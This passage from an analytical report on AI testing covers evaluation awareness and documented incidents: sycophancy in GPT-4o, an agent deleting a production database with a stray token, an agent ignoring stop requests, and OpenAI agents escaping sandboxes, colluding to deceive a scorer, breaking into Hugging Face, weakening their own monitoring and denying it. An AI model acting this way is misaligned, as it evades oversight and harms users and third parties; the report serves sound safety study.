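**measured failure rate = (share of trials recognized × failure rate when recognized) + (share not recognized × failure rate when not recognized)**

Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of test trials as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the rest. The measured misbehavior rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent. In real use, if the model mistakes 5.38 percent of conversations for tests, as the GPT-5.2 detector did, it will misbehave in about 4.7 percent of all conversations.

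If the model recognizes every trial, the test provides no information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. As with the turret on the parked vehicle, reweighting can't fix this. More trials don't help either, because they only tighten the rule-of-three bound on the failure rate in recognized tests.

Testers could discard every trial in which the model says it is being tested and score the rest. As Anthropic points out, this works only if models always say so when they recognize a test, and the type-hint experiments show that they may not. The discarded trials may also be the most extreme scenarios, so the score would reflect how the model behaves in milder ones.

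Some evaluators have declined to rely on results from tests that the model appeared to recognize. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite on blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. Heidari and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

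Outside testers face this problem as much as developers do. Apollo Research found that 58 percent of Sonnet 4.5's responses referred unambiguously to testing, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's system card. Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. An independent tester with recognizable scenarios may therefore learn less than a developer with realistic ones.

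*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. For example, a model may still recognize a test set in an office full of convincing emails if the job it is given makes no sense.

Tests that models can recognize are still useful in two ways. They can show that a new model behaves worse than its predecessor under the same conditions, although some of the change may arise because one model recognizes the test more often. A good result also shows that the model can act as its developers intended. If it then misbehaves in a similar situation in real use, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, and developers should treat the behavior as an alignment failure.

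## What do incidents after public release show?

Incidents after release provide evidence that no test can, because they happen in real use, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. An *incident* here is a documented event in which an AI system's behavior in use caused harm or nearly did. A single incident proves that a failure can get past a developer's tests, but it reveals little about how often that happens.

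A few incidents are documented well enough for an evaluator to answer the questions they would ask about a weapon that failed in the field: what had changed, which tests had already been run and what they showed, who noticed the failure, how long the correction took, and whether a feasible earlier test would have caught it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The company published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a short notice, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch. It adds that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

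For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes in how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

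A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* in the total, the scores are:

**frank answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w**

**flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w**

The frank answer scores higher when *w* is below one third. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores the frank one higher.

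**What the tests showed.** OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the launch.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking with the model and judging how it felt to use | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
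| A/B test | A small number of real users, measured by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

None of these tests measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

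Some expert testers were uneasy, but OpenAI launched because users in the trial had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the experts' judgment.

That criticism is fair in this case, but it doesn't mean expert doubts should always prevail. Testers may also feel that something is slightly off about many harmless updates. OpenAI did not report how often that happens, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong a warning the testers' doubts were.

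**Discovery and correction.** The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

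An earlier test would probably have caught the problem, and it needn't have been more realistic than the A/B test, in which real users did whatever they normally did with ChatGPT. In the terms used above for AI tests, the A/B test was a developer's test under real conditions, and its results were still misleading.

OpenAI's A/B trial relied on a flawed measure. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn them. A good score therefore showed that the training had worked, not that the answers were good for users. Operational testers of a truck ask whether the unit completed its mission, which is separate from whether the crew liked driving it. OpenAI could have asked reviewers to compare a sample of the trial conversations with the Model Spec, or tested the model on prompts that invite flattery. The company has since said it would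 add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behavior block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

### Grok's July 2025 posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

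According to xAI, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 unexpectedly added a set of obsolete instructions to the ones Grok was following. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X.

To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or alter one part of a system at a time to see whether its behavior changes. It traced the problem to a few lines of instructions to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. These lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

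The extracts describe no test of the update before it went live. xAI could have run the new configuration on a sample of recent threads, including hostile ones. Staff noticed the bad replies within hours, and xAI later studied them closely enough to isolate particular lines, so a test would probably have produced them too. Testers would have had to use the exact configuration that was about to go live, because reading the instructions xAI meant to use would not have revealed the obsolete ones.

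The cause is in some doubt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The worst posts came after the later change, which supports xAI's explanation, but the two changes could still have combined to cause them.

Failures of this kind go back to at least February 2023. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts how, that month, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot extracted its hidden instructions and got it to drop its intended persona.

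### An agent that deleted a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's main database, which was hosted by a company called Railway.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the events within about two days in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with a password or key and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required a *token*, a string of characters that gives a program access to an online service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also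 allowed deletions.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held live customer data, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. Crane restored a copy that was three months old, so when customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, the rental companies had no record of their reservations.

Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Its answer is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the action.

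Earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had produced mixed results, according to Anthropic's system card. In more than 100 scripted coding scenarios, some of which involved destroying data volumes, the model was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. In tests with graphical interfaces, Anthropic made tasks impossible to complete properly but left an improper shortcut available, such as taking someone's login details. Opus 4.6 used the most flagrant shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor but used other unapproved workarounds more often, even when its instructions discouraged them. Anthropic's staff had also seen it take access tokens without permission during internal use.

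So Anthropic knew before release that the model sometimes behaved this way. A better result than the predecessor's does not show how often the model actually fails, and about 100 scenarios are too few to reveal a rare failure.

**Whose test would have caught it?** Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, Railway provided the storage service, and PocketOS supplied the rules and the token, so each could test its own part. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, explains that the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent instead used an older interface that deleted volumes immediately.

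A test with a powerful token in a stray file and a fake database would have required few resources. It might have taken many runs to produce the failure, but the first deletion would have shown that there was no undo period. But no single company was responsible for the whole system in the way that a program office is responsible for a weapon.

Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also extended the 48-hour undo period to the older interface.

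### An agent that forgot an instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to review her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. She messaged it several times over about three minutes, including "Stop don't do anything", but it continued until she ran to the computer it was operating on.

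Yue said she had become overconfident because the same procedure had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the emails it reads. When this space fills up, the agent compresses earlier text and loses some details, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. Yue concluded that her instruction to wait was among the lost details.

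Yue's weeks with the toy inbox, like the developmental test of the parked turret, never produced the condition that caused the failure. One session on a copy of a large inbox, with deletion switched off, would probably have exposed it. OpenClaw's developers could have run this test as easily as Yue could.

### Alignment failure or something else?

Incidents after public release have different causes, though news reports often describe them all as AI "going rogue". Some are alignment failures, and others are errors in which the system lacks the skill or information to get the task right. A person can also misuse a system or configure it badly. One incident may involve several of these causes.

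| Case | Evidence of an alignment failure | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | An earlier version gave more balanced answers, and the Model Spec discouraged flattery | A new mix of reward signals |
| Grok | It put an engaging reply ahead of the values xAI had given it | Obsolete instructions, and provocation by some users |
| PocketOS | The agent used a token for a purpose nobody had approved and deleted data without asking | A mistaken belief about what the volume held, a token with too much power, and no way to undo the deletion |
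| Yue's inbox | The agent ignored messages telling it to stop, if they reached the model | Loss of the original instruction |
| 48,000 deleted files | None apparent | Mishandling of links between folders |
| A live database mistaken for a test one | None clear | A mistake about which database was which, and unrestricted permissions |

The last two cases are also from 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted the files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes the database case, which involved Claude Opus 5. Backups restored only part of the data.

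The GPT-4o incident is the clearest alignment failure in the table. Grok's is harder to classify because the model followed instructions that xAI had not meant to give it. If the test article is the whole deployed system, it failed to behave as xAI intended, but if it is the model alone, much of the fault lies in the configuration.

The PocketOS agent made a factual mistake about the volume, but this doesn't explain why it used a token it had found in an unrelated file when it could have asked Crane what to do. Repeating the task many times in a copy of the environment would help separate the mistake from the decision to use the token. If the agent stopped deleting the volume once it knew the data was live, the deletion was mainly an error. If it still used the token, that decision was a matter of alignment.

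The interpretation of Yue's case depends on whether OpenClaw passed her messages to the model while it was still working, which her screenshots don't show. The model may have received the messages and ignored them, or OpenClaw may have held them until the model finished its current work, in which case the model could not have acted on them sooner.

### Collections of incidents

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents. These collections could in principle show whether such cases are typical, but they mostly depend on the same few accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469 and includes the word "reportedly". A news story filed under that incident retells Crane's post.

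Summaries can also introduce mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a monitor entry with an AI-written summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's account, 30 hours was the time since the deletion, and his customers were already working again from the old backup. Railway then recovered the missing data. A researcher who relied on this entry to judge the incident's severity would overstate it.

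Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells software to protect companies' data from such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the count suggests that PocketOS was not an isolated incident.

Bajaj's August 2026 paper on "Evaluation Blindness" classifies incidents by the part of the system that failed and by how people discovered the failure. Its main finding is that 53 percent of incidents were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

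The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymized failure patterns. The 53 percent figure comes from the 36 public cases, 19 of which were silent.

| Type of failure | Public cases | Silent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
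| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 |
| Drift in the model's behavior | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |

The evaluation failures are silent by definition, because the category covers cases where the measuring system was at fault. Without them, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45 percent.

Bajaj labeled all the incidents alone. A second engineer classified 20 of them and agreed every time, but only on the type of failure, so the comparison doesn't check the "silent" label, which the main finding depends on. Bajaj also defines "silent" in two ways, one based on how a failure was discovered and the other on whether discovery took weeks or months. The GPT-4o episode would count as silent under the first definition, because user feedback helped to reveal it, but it was discovered too quickly to meet the second.

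The choice of cases is a larger problem. They come from court documents, regulators, company reports and the press, and they include the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999 that has little in common with a language model. In another case, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The model clearly made an error, and the lawyer used it carelessly. None of the categories is for alignment failures. The 53 percent therefore can't be used as an estimate for AI systems in general.

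The paper's most useful idea for testing is its distinction between incidental and structural blindness. Blindness is *incidental* when existing signals could reveal a failure but nobody has set up the measurement, and *structural* when no available signal could reveal it. Bajaj considers most of the evaluation, drift and connection failures incidental. GPT-4o's sycophancy also fits that description, since OpenAI could have tested for it but had not.

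### What incident reports leave out

People report the harms they can see. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and Grok's posts were public. Few users would notice calculator hacking, in which a model only pretends to have searched the web, and if a model concealed a goal, users would have nothing to report. The lack of well-documented cases of scheming by released models is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

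Evidence for an incident can be weak even when the harm is highly visible. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season from a production server. Such a loss would be hard to miss, but Tom's Hardware still qualified the claim with "reportedly" in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of uses, which incident reports almost never include. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million agent tasks, agents caused damage about once in 5,300 tasks; if they came from a billion, about once in 5.3 million. A rise in reports could mean that agents had become less reliable, that people were using them more, or that journalists had become more interested.

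Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Claude models were involved in three of the 2026 cases above, which may be because they cause more damage than competing models or because programmers use them more.

OpenAI and xAI wrote the main accounts of their own failures. They had training records and logs that outsiders lacked, but they were also interested parties who chose what to publish. Accounts can also come late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

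Customers have interests too. Crane had contacted a lawyer by the time he published his account, which blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events and differ mostly over responsibility, so the sequence is more reliable.

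### What the cases still establish

Incidents after public release show that a failure is possible, even if the known incidents are a biased sample. Deployed systems have flattered users against their developer's written policy, and an agent has used access that nobody meant to give it. Neither case involved an attacker, and earlier tests didn't stop either failure.

In each of the four main cases, an inexpensive test would probably have exposed the fault or at least the missing safeguard. By the earlier distinction, these were missed failures rather than deployment-only ones. They do not show that most failures in use are of this kind, because incidents with simple causes are easier to explain and document and so are probably overrepresented. The right test is also easier to think of once the failure is known.

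In two of the cases, the developer had a warning. OpenAI's experts had sensed a problem with GPT-4o, and Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 take tokens. Similarly, weapons program offices often knew about significant problems before the operational test. More realistic tests would not have been enough in these cases, because the developers also had to decide which results should delay a release.

The cases also show a limit to correcting problems after release. OpenAI could return hundreds of millions of people to an older model in about a day, but could not take back the advice they had already received. The PocketOS agent finished in nine seconds, too fast for any monitoring team to step in. Agents that can take irreversible actions need protection in place beforehand, through narrower permissions or a delay like the one Railway added.

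## Does real use begin before public release?

The products in the incidents above were already on the market. But a model can also cause harm while its developer is training or testing it, or during *internal deployment*, the real use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Many AI companies' safety policies at the time focused on tests before release, an approach that suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people who use them. But thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying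 its weights to computers outside the company. METR thought this last risk could arise even during training.

A company can end the risks from public or internal use of a model by stopping that use. But as METR noted, thieves can still steal a trained model for as long as the company keeps its weights. METR therefore recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommended that they monitor internal use and disclose how they decide whether to build more powerful models.

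### What release still adds

Public release still matters, because it gives a model far more users, tools and opponents. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users reached far more people, and more kinds of people, than any company employs. The PocketOS deletion depended on one customer's stray token and another company's old interface. Employees are also less likely than strangers to try to trick a model into helping with a crime.

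METR accepted much of this. It agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms from malicious users, and called such testing probably necessary but insufficient. The disagreement is therefore about harms that require no outside users, only a capable model, a hard task and a way to reach other computers. METR's article cited no case of a model causing such harm, but there were several by the summer of 2026.

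### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into it while taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. On August 26, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

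Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which conflicts with the company's account.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, and intended them to have no access to the internet or to one another.

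According to OpenAI, the trouble began in May, while it was still training new research models. Agents found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server, and later used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team removed exposed passwords and keys, blocked a known route and rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The cybersecurity tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

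OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the new board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 percent of the agents used the board. When a company runs so many agents at once, even a fairly uncommon failure can involve hundreds of them, and these agents could share what they learned.

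The agents used previously unknown security flaws and login details they had found online to take control of some of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). From July 13 the agents turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and two days later it publicly disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face attack.

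### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data without exploiting the assigned weakness, but a published paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive the scorer, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

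OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A second paused because it thought the action was unauthorized, then continued when another agent posted "GO". An agent with an impossible task could have stopped and reported the problem, as OpenAI now trains its models to do. The attack was therefore an alignment failure, although the impossible tasks helped cause it.

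The case also complicates the evidence on evaluation awareness. Most studies of large commercial models suggest that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. These agents knew they were being tested, but they kept attacking after they had the answer because of how they reasoned about the scorer. Recognizing a test may improve a model's behavior when it thinks the test is about its conduct, but worsen that behavior when it thinks only the score counts.

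**Strength of the evidence.** Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the team evaluated, though on a small scale.

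METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The researchers acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

Their investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13. It left out the earlier events in training, the breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. It therefore independently supports the findings on the number of agents and their motives, but the account of the missed warnings in May comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent evidence against itself, but it may have left some out.

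### A test more dangerous than the product

Engineers who drive a prototype truck around a proving ground put few outsiders at risk. OpenAI's test was probably more dangerous than giving the same tasks to its public product, because the agents ran with fewer safeguards. The company wanted to learn what its models could do before deciding which safeguards they needed.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, so the test article was very different from the product. Removing safeguards is a reasonable way to measure a model's abilities, but it poorly predicts how the product will behave. The test also needs stronger outside controls to replace the missing safeguards.

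OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behavior seen in the attack. It was therefore partly testing the monitor on the same cases it had used to improve it.

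### Where the other cases arose

Forlini reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The table sorts the best-known cases, along with Anthropic's, by how each company was using its agents at the time.

| Case | What the agents did | How the company was using them |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, from May 2026 | Used a public website as a message board | Probably testing or development |
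| Australian Medicare portal, June | Breached a government data portal | Probably testing or development |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into another company's servers | Testing |
| OpenAI's research cluster, July | Gained administrator access | Testing |
| Anthropic's cases, disclosed in July | Escaped isolated test environments | Testing |
| Six cases that OpenAI published in September | Hid errors, misused login details or moved files online, among other things | Training and testing |
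| Two cases that OpenAI published in October | Weakened safety monitoring | Internal use |

Customers were not using any of these agents. This doesn't show that customers' agents are safer, because OpenAI found many of its cases by reviewing its own research, while customers' incidents more often become known when the customer complains, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion.

Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents to a German-language coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the incident because it resembled others it had already shared.

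*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's six September cases as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. All six involved unreleased models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

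The best evidence of how OpenAI was using this agent is indirect. California's attorney general sued the company in November, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes several attacks to OpenAI's "testing and development activities". The targets it lists include informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. These descriptions fit the wiki and the Medicare portal, but the passage names neither.

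**Weakened monitoring.** In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the agents were doing coding work for the company at the time and that OpenAI did not rate the cases among its most severe. Still, they are the clearest examples here of failures in real use before or without public release, because the agents were doing ordinary work with real permissions.

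Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also escaped from a test environment. In later reports, the two companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and difficult or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The similar causes suggest that the problem goes beyond one company's model or one badly configured server.

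The cases support METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but they provide no evidence about the other two risks METR named, theft of a model and misuse by employees. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, went further after the July attack, writing that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. That is true of harms like the break-in, but less true of flattery or dangerous advice, which do most of their damage once a product has many users.

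### When the operational phase begins

In defense, operational testing begins when ordinary troops receive a finished system. An AI agent may never be finished, and its developer's employees may rely on it long before the public does. A more useful starting point is when the agent first gets access to accounts, files or tools that let it affect people or systems outside a test. By that standard, the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring had entered the operational phase.

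Internal deployment gives a developer evidence from real use before release. The evidence is narrow, since AI company employees mostly use agents for work such as coding and research, and few are typical of the public. A developer could watch a model code reliably inside the company for a year and still learn little about how it treats a distressed teenager.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit the rule neatly, because OpenAI had not given them internet access. The earlier comparison of testers and conditions used OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations as an example of a developer testing under artificial conditions, but the conditions stopped being artificial when the agents reached another company's servers. Developers can't assume that a test of capable agents will stay artificial just because they designed it that way.

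Developmental tests of such agents therefore need their own protective measures, which should depend on what an agent could reach if it tried. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must secure long before anyone puts the research to use.

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the attack, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that better sandboxes, earlier tests and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than its builders. A developer should therefore plan for the sandbox to fail, and make sure someone will notice the failure and can stop the test.

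METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The October cases show a weakness in AI monitoring, because an agent with enough access may be able to interfere with its own monitor.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. A pause on that schedule would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which lasted days, but far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

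OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, to address its mistake in July, when it resumed testing before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Defense officials review a system's readiness before an operational test. A capable agent should get a similar review before a dangerous developmental test, and again before the test resumes after an incident.

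Often only the developer can know when a private test goes wrong, whereas customers can complain about a released product. After the July attack, METR urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or review these investigations.

METR also keeps its own collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior. METR grades each case by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much the agent deceived people. It warns that companies may have missed or failed to report much more severe incidents. The two critical incidents that OpenAI disclosed months late illustrate this risk. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to report depends on good monitoring.

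### The California lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He wants the court to order changes in how the company operates. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Xinhua.

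OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI's account supports part of the state's claim. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, and the server had crashed days before the attack. The company could have foreseen that agents might escape again, even if it couldn't have predicted which flaws they would exploit or which company they would attack. Pusateri's point about other labs doesn't weaken this argument, because a risk is easier to foresee when the whole industry recognizes it.

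The two sides also differ over how OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's August report states that OpenAI discovered the attack through its own security alert and investigation, then notified Hugging Face. Axios had earlier reported that OpenAI recognized the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed login details. In all three accounts, the attack was over before OpenAI understood that its agents were responsible.

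According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Johnson reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding details about the full set. Like other incident counts, the total doesn't give a failure rate, but anyone relying on the public cases in November would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents OpenAI had counted.

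## Can developers reproduce real use before release?

Many of the failures described so far appeared only when a model was used with real tasks, tools or users. A company with a product on the market has records of all three and can use them to test its next model. After release, it can check whether the test predicted what happened.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reproduce real use of ChatGPT with a method they called deployment simulation. They took real conversations with an existing model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted how often the new replies contained misbehavior. This is still a developmental test because the developer tests its own model, but the conditions are close to those of an operational test.

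### How deployment simulation works

Call the model already in use Y and its planned successor X. The method has five steps:

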